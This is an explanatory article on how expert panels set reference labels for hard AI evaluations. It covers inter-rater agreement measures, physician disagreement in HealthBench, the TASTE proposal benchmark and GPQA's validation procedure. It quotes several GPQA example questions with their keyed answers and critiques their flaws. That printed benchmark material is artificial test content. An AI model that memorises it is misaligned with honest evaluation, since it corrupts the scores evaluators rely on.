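# Expert panels as the source of correct answers for hard AI evaluation tasks

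## What a reference label is and how agreement is measured

An expert panel is a group of two or more qualified people who judge the same question to settle its answer. AI researchers use these panels to test systems on work that neither ordinary raters nor a program can mark, such as grading a suspicious scan or reviewing a scientific paper. The answer the experts settle on is the reference label, which counts as correct when a person or an AI system is scored. Each question, case or code change that needs a reference label is an item, and the reference labels for a set of items form its answer key.

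An example from peer review shows how hard an item can be. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some written by human reviewers and some by AI models. One of the papers described a faster way to simulate how molecules move. The method repeatedly solves a matrix equation as the simulation adds new molecular shapes. An AI reviewer objected that when two of these shapes are very similar, one of the matrices becomes nearly singular (its rows almost repeat one another), and the solver can then fail. It pointed out that neither the manuscript nor the code contained a safeguard. An expert labeling this item has to decide whether the criticism is correct.

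A reader without training in computational chemistry cannot tell whether the objection is correct. It is fluent and includes quotations from the paper, the source code and the software library's manual, but it would look just as convincing if the method avoided the problem in a way any specialist would recognise. Running the code can show that the solver crashes on a singular matrix, as the AI reviewer reported, but somebody still has to judge whether the paper's own simulations ever come near one and whether the missing safeguard amounts to a flaw in the paper. Until then, nobody can score a yes or no answer from a student, a professor or an AI model.

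### Where reference labels come from

The most reliable labels come from mechanical checks. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from what came before. A test suite runs software on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. People still have to write the formal statement or the tests, and can get them wrong, but the marking itself needs no expert. However, little work can be checked this way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervising a model step by step has worked best in mathematics, where a single step can have a verifiable answer, and that the open-ended work of AI agents often lacks such labels.

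A later outcome can also supply the label. A biopsy shows whether a growth was cancer, and an experiment shows whether a predicted reaction takes place. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, used outcomes where they could. They tested 44 language models and six physicians on written ultrasound reports. Two of the tasks asked for the BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Of the 316 cases in those tasks, 189 had a biopsy result, and most of the biopsied lesions were in the two categories that already signal suspicion. For the other 127, two senior physicians decided the category, with a third in reserve, and these cases were included only if the lesion had stayed stable for at least 12 months of follow-up. Two further tasks, assessing a patient's response to treatment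 and recommending follow-up, had no fixed right answer, so three senior physicians rated each answer on a five-point scale.

That study shows why expert judgment is needed when an answer can't be checked directly or confirmed by a later outcome. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies, the earliest from 1990, in which a panel decided what each patient had. They explain that most conditions lack a single error-free test, so the panel weighs the available evidence, such as the patient's history, scans and blood tests, much as a doctor would. Outside medicine, the outcome may arrive too late to be useful or cost too much to obtain. Sometimes there is no outcome at all. For example, no future event will reveal whether a criticism of a chemistry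 paper was important.

### The circularity problem

Measuring how good the experts are would require correct answers to compare theirs with, but the experts are needed because nobody has those answers. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes the same problem for linguists who label texts, who can't be checked against reference material because they are creating it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, add that labelling would be unnecessary if the true answer were available for every item.

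The usual ways of checking labellers often rely on expert judgment too. Managers of large labelling projects mix in control items with known answers to catch careless workers, but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) notes that those answers often come from experts. A second panel could check the first, but then somebody would have to check the second. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls this an infinite monitoring chain.

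Careless study design can make the measurement even more circular by including the system under test in the panel that sets the reference label. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* evaluated commercial AI software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. A commentary on the study objected that it took the majority opinion of its own participants, including the software, as the truth. Excluding the software from the panel fixes that fault, but not the deeper problem that no surgical finding or later outcome confirms the radiologists' opinions.

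*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026) reports a model's accuracy separately from its agreement with experts. The study had a tissue diagnosis for each of 90 growths on the surface of the eye, along with the joint opinion of three specialists who had not seen the tissue results. Judged against the tissue diagnoses, ChatGPT-4o correctly separated cancerous and precancerous growths from benign ones in 78.9% of cases. Its agreement with the specialists measures how closely its answers matched theirs, not how often it was right. When a panel's opinion is the only reference available, researchers can compute only agreement, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

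### What the labels are for

The obvious use of reference labels is to score AI systems. In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists accepted 86.2% of the best-scoring AI model's criticisms as correct, compared with 92.3% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper.

The other use of the labels is to score the people who oversee AI systems, which matters for safety research on scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' definition of scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods try to make judging work easier than doing it. One method, discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splits a task into parts that people can check. Another has AI systems argue for and against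 a claim in front of a human judge.

To test whether such a method works, an experimenter needs items that the judge could not settle alone, with reference labels that the judge does not see. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, is one source. The experimenter then compares how often judges reach the reference label with and without the method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who believe an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it inappropriately. The labels help experimenters detect this by showing whether the system's answer was right.

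Evaluations should also score an overseer's confidence. Suppose an overseer says they are "90% sure" of each of 50 verdicts. If their confidence tracks their accuracy, about 45 of those verdicts should match the reference labels. If only 30 do, the overseer is overconfident, and a developer who relies on that confidence to release a system is taking a larger risk than it appears. This test assumes the reference labels are correct, because errors in them can make a well-calibrated overseer look overconfident.

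### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Researchers have no outside standard to check the labels against, so they compare the experts' labels with one another. Artstein reasons that if people who follow the same written guidelines and work separately arrive at the same labels, the procedure is reproducible, and that an irreproducible procedure cannot be expected to yield correct labels. The experts must work separately because agreement reached by discussing a case may reflect the discussion more than a shared understanding of the task.

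The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items to which two experts give the same label. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead. Artstein gives the example of two labellers searching a text for passages that rename a gene, where about 200 of some 19,000 words and symbols belong to such passages. The labellers could each mark 200 words and symbols, with none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text, because nearly all of it is plainly not about renaming a gene. Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible labels. Two people guessing evenly between two labels will agree half the time, and among three labels a third of the time.

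Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Write Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement to expect if each expert handed out labels at random, but in the same proportions as he or she really used them. Then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

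Say that two experts each judge whether 100 exam questions are valid. Each calls 80 of them valid, and they agree on 80 of the 100:

| | Expert B: valid | Expert B: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: valid | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert A: not valid | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.80. By chance, both experts would say "valid" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and "not valid" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. In the table, at least one expert rejected 30 of the questions, but both rejected only 10 of them. If the two experts are being used to find bad questions, this low overlap matters more than the 80% raw agreement.

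Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from all the experts' labels pooled together. For the table above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when the data are messier, because it accepts any number of experts and handles items that some experts skipped. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. On a graded scale, for example, it can treat "significant" against "not significant" as a wider split than "significant" against "marginally significant". Artstein and Poesio warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that different ways of weighting disagreements give different alphas for the same labels.

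Computational linguists have mostly accepted agreement coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, and sometimes slightly lower values, but no principle sets the threshold, and the choice of coefficient can determine whether a study meets it. In the peer-review study, two scientists independently judged the correctness of 908 criticisms and agreed on 85.8% of them. Kappa was 0.28, which is "fair" on the conventional scale. Both scientists judged most criticisms correct, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 80%, which left little room to do better. Kim and colleagues preferred another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. For the same judgments, AC1 was 0.82, or "almost perfect". Both values are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about chance agreement, so a reader learns little from seeing only one.

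A single coefficient can also hide low agreement on the items that matter most. Artstein describes four people who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 on replies that tried to answer the question. On evasive replies, which made up about half of the material, it was 0.097, hardly better than chance. The overall figure was high because the raters could tell direct answers from evasions. In the same way, a panel's agreement on a test that mixes easy and hard questions may be high because of the easy ones.

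### What agreement cannot show

These formulas do not include the correct answer. If each of the 100 exam questions is in fact either valid or not, exactly one expert is right on each of the 20 where they differ. On the 80 where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the table looks the same in either case. The experts' average accuracy is 90% if all 80 shared answers are right and 10% if all 80 are wrong, but kappa is 0.375 both times. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who agree on everything could have any level of accuracy.

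The realistic worry is that experts share some errors, not that they are wrong on all 80 items. Labellers may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out, or rely on the same rules of thumb, according to *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026). For example, two chemists could both dismiss the objection about the nearly singular matrix because people in their subfield assume the solver can handle it. They would then be in false agreement, meaning that both gave the same wrong answer.

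The direct way to detect this is to get labels for some of the items from another source, by biopsy, experiment or proof, and compare the panel's answers with them. This is worth doing wherever possible, but items with such labels may differ from items without them. In the ultrasound study, most of the biopsied breast lesions had already looked suspicious, so a panel's record on them would be weaker evidence of how well it labels the rest.

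## How often experts disagree, and why

Unlike a shared mistake, a disagreement between experts is visible in their answers. The right response depends on what caused it. Suppose two chemists judge the AI reviewer's objection about the nearly singular matrix, and one marks it correct while the other marks it incorrect.

Experts may disagree because one of them has made a slip, such as overlooking a line of code that discards molecular shapes too similar to those already in use. She knows enough to judge the objection and would correct herself if somebody pointed to the line.

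The disagreement may instead come from an item defect, which is a fault in the question or its answer key. If the instructions don't explain what it means for the objection to be "correct", one chemist may judge whether the solver can fail, while the other judges whether it failed in the paper's own simulations. Both could be right, because they are answering different questions.

Experts can also disagree because some of them lack relevant knowledge. A chemist who has never used this solver may not know how it behaves when a matrix is nearly singular, and she won't learn that by rereading the paper.

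Finally, the chemists may agree on all the facts and still give different answers. Both might expect the solver to crash about once in a thousand runs, but one thinks a published method should never crash without warning, while the other thinks that rate is good enough for research software. They disagree about how serious a weakness must be to count as a flaw, or about how much reliability matters compared with speed.

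Discussion works best on slips, because one chemist only has to show the other the line she missed. It can also close a gap in knowledge if the better-informed chemist has evidence to show, such as a test run. If he merely insists and she defers, the panel has recorded one opinion twice. Discussion can reveal a defect in an item, but someone then has to rewrite the item and ask the experts again. It cannot settle a difference over thresholds, because if one chemist gives way, the label depends on who was more stubborn. The test's designers would do better to set the threshold themselves or drop the item.

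### The error that a split implies

Disagreement also limits how accurate the experts can be. Take a set of items that each have two possible answers, one of them right. Whenever two experts differ on an item, exactly one of them is wrong. Let d be the share of items on which they differ and b the share on which both are wrong. An item on which they differ adds one error to their combined total, and an item on which both are wrong adds two. Their error rates e₁ and e₂ therefore sum to d + 2b, and

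average error = (e₁ + e₂) / 2 = d/2 + b

When two experts give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they differ on 20 of 100 exam questions, their average error rate is at least 10%. One of them could still be right on all 100, in which case the other is wrong on the 20 where they differ.

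The bound also holds for items with more than two possible answers, because when two experts disagree, at least one is wrong, and both may be. For a larger panel, d is the share of pairs of experts who disagree.

A high rate of disagreement can show that a panel is unreliable, but agreement sets no upper limit on error, because b, the share of mistakes that the experts have in common, does not show up in their answers. A panel that rarely disagrees may therefore still be unreliable.

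The bound applies only if each item has one right answer. If the chemists differ over what counts as a flaw, neither has made a mistake, and half their disagreement rate does not measure their competence.

### Physicians grading AI replies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models reply to people with health questions. It includes a large set of grades from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the causes of disagreement in those grades. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's reply and one written criterion that a good reply should meet. The physician marks whether the reply meets it.

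186 physicians made 60,896 such judgments on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders and none had more than five. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would differ on about 35% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore a little under 0.4. If every case has one right mark, the d/2 bound implies that at least 11% of the physicians' judgments were wrong.

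Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the marks into three parts by source. Differences in leniency between physicians, meaning how much more readily some mark criteria as met across all their cases, accounted for 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven graders they identified as outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a project with this problem could not solve it by dismissing its harshest and most lenient graders.

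The criterion, which the study calls the rubric, accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether replies passed, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. But it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement between physicians, depending on the statistical model.

The remaining 81.8% is the residual, the variation that neither a physician's general leniency nor a criterion's general difficulty explains. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it using two terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise is a physician's individual reaction to a particular case, such as when a doctor who is lenient about most things is strict about antibiotics. Occasion noise is the variation in one physician's judgment of the same case from day to day.

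However, the residual also includes variation that isn't disagreement, because some replies meet their criterion and others don't, and the model has no separate term for this. The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of graders differ, or about 0.11 here. The residual variance is 0.148, so more than a quarter of it must come from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about. The 81.8% figure therefore can't be read as the share of disagreement that depends on the individual case. The safer conclusion is that neither lenient physicians nor particular criteria explain much of the disagreement.

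The quality of the reply mattered more. Physicians mostly agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over those in between. They split on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates and on 1.9% in the group with nearly unanimous passes. Part of this pattern comes from the calculation itself. The researchers measured quality by the share of physicians who marked the criterion as met, which can be near one half only if they split. When the researchers left each case's own marks out of the quality estimate, the relationship held but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

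The most useful finding concerns uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations according to whether anything important was uncertain, and whether more information could have resolved it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the disagreement rates for 8,526 cases built on these conversations:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
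|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Experts split in 28% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with about 13% of cases with no uncertainty. The odds of a split (split cases divided by unanimous ones) were therefore 2.55 times as high. When the uncertainty was a real medical one, the odds were almost the same as with no uncertainty, with a ratio of 1.01.

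Missing context could divide two physicians. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe and doesn't mention kidney disease or pregnancy, one physician may picture a healthy adult while another worries about the exceptions. Where medicine has no firm answer, physicians may still agree on what a good reply should tell the patient. Test makers can add a missing detail much more easily than they can settle an open medical question, but adding it isn't always desirable, because some of HealthBench's criteria test whether a model asks for the missing information.

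These tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if every conversation were complete. The comparison is also observational, and the conversations with missing context may have had criteria that were harder to judge for other reasons.

Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict which cases would divide physicians. A model using the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and similar features ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. No medical specialty stood out as especially contentious. Physicians grading within their apparent specialty disagreed about as often as others, but the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

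The study's main limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When those two disagree, there is no majority, and the data do not show whether a third physician would have found the case easy. No physician graded the same case twice either, so the data cannot separate stable differences in how physicians judge particular cases (pattern noise) from day-to-day variation in each physician's judgment (occasion noise). A larger panel would average out the day-to-day variation, but if physicians hold stable and opposing views, it would only measure their division more precisely.

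### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Research on breast biopsies gives some idea of how large occasion noise can be. In 2015 Elmore, Longton and colleagues compared pathologists' diagnoses of biopsy slides with reference diagnoses that a panel of experienced pathologists had agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the diagnoses matched in 75.3% of readings overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding of cells that look abnormal but are not cancer. As with the replies in HealthBench, the experts had the most trouble with cases in the middle of the scale.

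In a 2017 follow-up study, Jackson and colleagues showed pathologists the same slides again later. For atypia, the pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. These slides plausibly lie so close to the boundary between two diagnoses that small changes in attention, or in where the pathologist places that boundary, can change the diagnosis. A gap in knowledge is an unlikely explanation because the same person read the slide both times, and so are differing values, unless the pathologists' values changed between readings.

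The d/2 bound also applies to one pathologist's two readings of the same slide. If each slide has one correct diagnosis, at least one reading is wrong whenever the two differ. They differed for 47% of the atypia slides, so at least 23.5% of the readings were wrong. A second pathologist would face the same borderline slides, so a disagreement between two pathologists may be little evidence of which one is better.

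The reference diagnoses in the 2015 study were themselves a panel's opinion, so the 48% measures agreement with that panel, not accuracy.

### Researchers judging research proposals

The quality of a research idea is harder to establish than a medical diagnosis, which can draw on biopsies, written guidelines and long experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The work was part of a fellowship at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. To create the reference labels, the team had to find proposals on which researchers agreed at all.

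An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship and wrote questions that could have prompted them. One question was what research would help when defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The model then generated 135 new proposals of roughly 280 words each from a final set of 45 such questions.

The team then recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. Working alone, each scored three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners, and revised their scores separately.

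In their initial scores, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not. But the evidence is thin, because the 68% rests on a few dozen comparisons and more than half of the confident preferences came from a single researcher.

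Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main reason. Most of the reasons fit one of the four causes:

| Main reason for the disagreement | Share | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Slip |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Item defect |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Item defect |
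| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Gap in knowledge |
| Different expectations about how well a technique would work | 23% | A fact that nobody yet knows |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Values |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Discussion could in principle settle the disagreements that came from misreading or from not knowing earlier work, which make up about a quarter of the total. Clearer proposals and instructions might have prevented another 11%. In the largest group, the researchers expected different results, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes. These disagreements are about facts, but only running the experiment would settle them, because neither researcher has the evidence to convince the other.

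Experts can still disagree after a good discussion because they value different things. In one discussion, a researcher ranked a proposal highest because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark only from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The reference label for each pair is that researcher's preference, not a panel's vote.

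Baig and colleagues checked the labels against the other researchers' scores. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the label's author. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures come from clear cases, chosen because one expert felt sure and saw a large difference. Safety researchers' agreement about proposals in general was close to chance.

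A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about 10 minutes per proposal, and thought that too short to form a considered opinion. The study's timetable matches the estimate, since the researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them. Ten minutes is enough to read 280 words carefully, but not to look up earlier work or think through whether an experiment would succeed. More time might have removed some slips and gaps in knowledge, though probably not the differences in values.

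The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did not clearly beat guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The models disagreed with the labels partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told graders not to do. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

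These scores measure how well a model predicts researchers' preferences, and the preferred proposal might not have led to the better research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted their outcomes while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The study compared the compute the model needed to reach a given score with that needed by the best of at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

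That shows that a model's score on research judgment can depend heavily on whether the labels come from opinions or results. It does not prove the researchers in TASTE wrong, because choosing a problem and designing experiments for one are different skills, and the two benchmarks tested different models.

### Comparing the fields

It is tempting to rank fields by how well their experts agree, but the published rates mostly cannot support a ranking. Correcting them for chance already changes the order:

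| Judgment | What the rate compares | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a criticism of a scientific paper correct? | Two scientists | 85.8% | 0.28 (kappa) |
| Does an AI reply meet a medical criterion? | Pairs of physicians | about 78% | about 0.38 (alpha) |
| Which safety proposal is better? (clear cases) | One researcher's label and other researchers' scores | 77% | 0.54 |
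| Which safety proposal is better? (all initial scores) | Two researchers | 53% | 0.06 |

The scientists judging criticisms have the highest raw agreement but only the third-highest agreement after correcting for chance, because they marked most criticisms correct and would often have agreed by chance. The physicians look as consistent as the researchers judging clear cases when measured by raw agreement, but chance alone would give the physicians about 65% agreement and the researchers only 50%.

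Even after the correction, the rows are not fully comparable, because TASTE uses pairs selected for being clear, whereas the HealthBench rate includes borderline replies. The biopsy study's 75.3% would not fit in the table because it compares individuals with a panel's joint diagnosis instead of with one another. Other medical figures use different measures. Borgohain and Mariathas cite disagreement rates of 30% to 40% among radiologists, and a kappa of 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression in trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5.

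Some figures look like agreement rates but measure something else. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in China wrote answers to 285 medical cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 34% of the criteria. The physicians who wrote them may have left out points they wouldn't dispute, so the unmet two-thirds doesn't measure how much the two groups disagreed.

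Very low agreement also makes other results hard to interpret. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers choose between AI-generated proposals and reworded versions of human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. The result would have looked much the same if they had all been guessing, so it doesn't show that the AI's proposals were as good as the human ones.

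## How GPQA's questions were validated by experts

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. The name is short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and "Google-proof" means a skilled person from outside the field will usually get a question wrong even with free use of the web. Belshaw notes in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* that the questions were meant to be hard enough for such research.

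Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, includes a few example questions on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. One lists four proteins that work in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and asks which one's mutations a father is least likely to pass on. The solver has to know not only that children get their mitochondria from their mothers, which many people know, but also that most mitochondrial proteins come from genes in the cell nucleus, which fathers do pass on. The answer is NADH dehydrogenase 2, the only one of the four that comes from a gene inside the mitochondrion.

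Rein's team had experts test one another's questions to check that the answer key was right. A program can check only whether a model's answer matches the key, and non-experts can't verify the key because the questions are designed to be too hard for them.

### The procedure

First, an expert writes a question with four options, marks one as correct and explains why. The three wrong options should look plausible to someone who only partly understands the subject.

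A validator from the same field then answers the question without seeing the correct answer, and comments on the question. The writer can use the comments to revise the question once. A second validator answers the revised version and comments on it.

Three skilled non-experts also tried each question, with unrestricted web access. Rein's team offered them large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. They chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their attempts measure how hard a question is but provide little evidence about whether its keyed answer is right.

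Finally, when a validator and the writer chose different answers, the team read the validator's responses to find out who had made the mistake. They could do this because some validators described their own mistakes after learning the writer's answer.

The order of the steps leaves two gaps. The writer may revise a question after the first validator answers it, so that answer does not always apply to the published version. The second validator sees the final wording, but any fault they find comes after the only round of revision.

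The main version of GPQA has 448 questions. Most AI developers report scores on a stricter subset of 198, called the diamond set. To qualify, a question must meet two conditions:

- Both validators chose the keyed answer, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- At most one of the three non-experts chose the keyed answer.

Later works often omit the second half of the first condition. For example, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the diamond set as requiring correct answers from both validators. However, a diamond question may have only one validator who independently matched the answer key, if the other admitted to making an error.

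### What the 65% and 74% figures measure

Across all the questions that the team collected, before any filtering, validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the validator explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake. Rein and colleagues counted those cases as agreement too, which gives

0.65 + (0.25 × 0.35) = 0.7375, or about 74%.

Neither figure measures the share of answer keys that are correct. Suppose that two validators each answer the same 100 questions, and 130 of their 200 answers match the key. The other 70 answers could all come from 35 questions on which both validators disagreed with the key, or from 70 questions on which only one did. The keys to the disputed questions would be much more doubtful in the first case.

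A mismatch may also be the validator's fault. Experts in the same subfield can know different things, and a validator who lacks one fact may never realise that the writer was right. If each question has one right answer, the d/2 bound means that the average error rate of writers and validators is at least 17.5%, but it doesn't show who made the errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had the same difficulty with medical questions. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions from MedQA, which was written for US practice, and on 97 of them neither chose the keyed answer. The researchers could not tell whether those questions were hard, the key was wrong, or clinicians trained in UK practice were following different standards. Some clinicians may also have been swayed by an AI model's answer they had read, which contradicted the key in 80% of cases. The researchers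 marked all 97 questions as unreliable without deciding who was right.

Matches can also mislead, because a validator may guess correctly by luck or agree with the writer on a wrong answer. Discounting the errors that validators later admitted, which raises their accuracy from 65% to 74%, adds another risk, because a validator who reads a confident explanation of the "correct" answer may concede too easily. An admission of error is more convincing when the validator can identify the mistake, such as a dropped minus sign, than when they merely accept the writer's account.

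Both figures have been misreported. The 74% is the experts' accuracy after discounting mistakes they identified as their own, with no questions removed, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as their accuracy after discounting questions they had identified as flawed. The 65% is the experts' accuracy on the full, unfiltered collection, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, gives it as the accuracy of PhD experts on the 198 diamond questions. Validators' accuracy on the diamond set would not be a fair measure of human performance, because the team selected those questions partly for the validators' success on them.

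### The accuracy ceiling

Errors in an answer key limit what a high score can mean. If 26 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 74. A model that scores 84 must have given at least 10 of the key's wrong answers.

Rein uses this reasoning to defend benchmarks that contain mistakes. If a model learns to answer the sound questions before it starts to match the errors in the answer key, its score tracks its scientific ability up to the accuracy ceiling, which is the share of questions that are sound. Gains beyond the ceiling may only reflect better matching of the errors. On this view, a test with many bad questions can still show that a model scoring 60% knows more than one scoring 40%, as long as both scores are below the ceiling.

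Rein suggests estimating the ceiling on model accuracy from the rate at which experts agree with the answer key, which would put it at about 74% for the full collection. This rough estimate could be too low or too high. Validators who answer sound questions incorrectly pull the agreement rate below the true ceiling, and a model could then score above 74% by knowing more than they do. The estimate is too high if validators agree with answers in the key that are wrong.

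The diamond set should have a higher ceiling, because each of its questions passed validation. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of diamond questions are sound, probably near the top of that range, so he considers it reasonable to compare models that score above 74% on the set. However, he describes his view that false agreement is rare as an intuition that nobody had measured. The true share could also be below 74%, because that figure counts every match as a sign of a sound question.

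### Flawed questions with predictable answers

Rein qualifies the ceiling argument by noting that experts can often work out what a flawed question was meant to ask and then agree on its answer.

His example is a physics question about a depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise that scrambles a quantum bit with some probability. Physicists describe such a channel with a set of matrices called Kraus operators. The question refers to the Kraus operators of a "state", but only a channel, which transforms one state into another, has them.

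The first validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and said they liked the question. They also noted that a solver could skip the calculation by checking which options meet certain mathematical conditions. The second validator spotted the faulty wording and proposed a correction, but the only round of revision was already over, so the error stayed in. According to Rein, one of the operators also had the wrong coefficient. A physicist who contacted him after the release could still confirm the answer marked correct, because it had two properties that any valid channel must have. One of these, completeness, in effect requires the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to 1.

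The answer key was therefore usable even though the question had at least one clear defect. Responses like the first validator's raise the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. That response was good evidence for the keyed answer but contained no sign of the faulty wording.

One of the chemistry questions that Vals AI prints as examples has a worse fault. A chemist dissolves 0.056 grams of iron in 10 mL of hydrobromic acid (0.1 moles per litre), then slowly adds a permanganate solution (0.02 moles per litre). The permanganate reacts first with the iron and then with the bromide from the acid. The task is to find the number of equivalence points (moments when the iron or the bromide has just been used up) and the volume of permanganate solution needed to reach each one. The answer key lists two, at 25 mL and 35 mL.

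The arithmetic gives different volumes. There is about 1 millimole of iron, and each unit of permanganate reacts with five of iron, so the iron uses 0.2 millimoles of permanganate, or 10 mL of the solution. The bromide uses another 10 mL. The two points should therefore fall at 10 mL and 20 mL, but that pair is not among the options. The quantities in the question are also inconsistent, because the stated amount of acid can dissolve only half of the iron.

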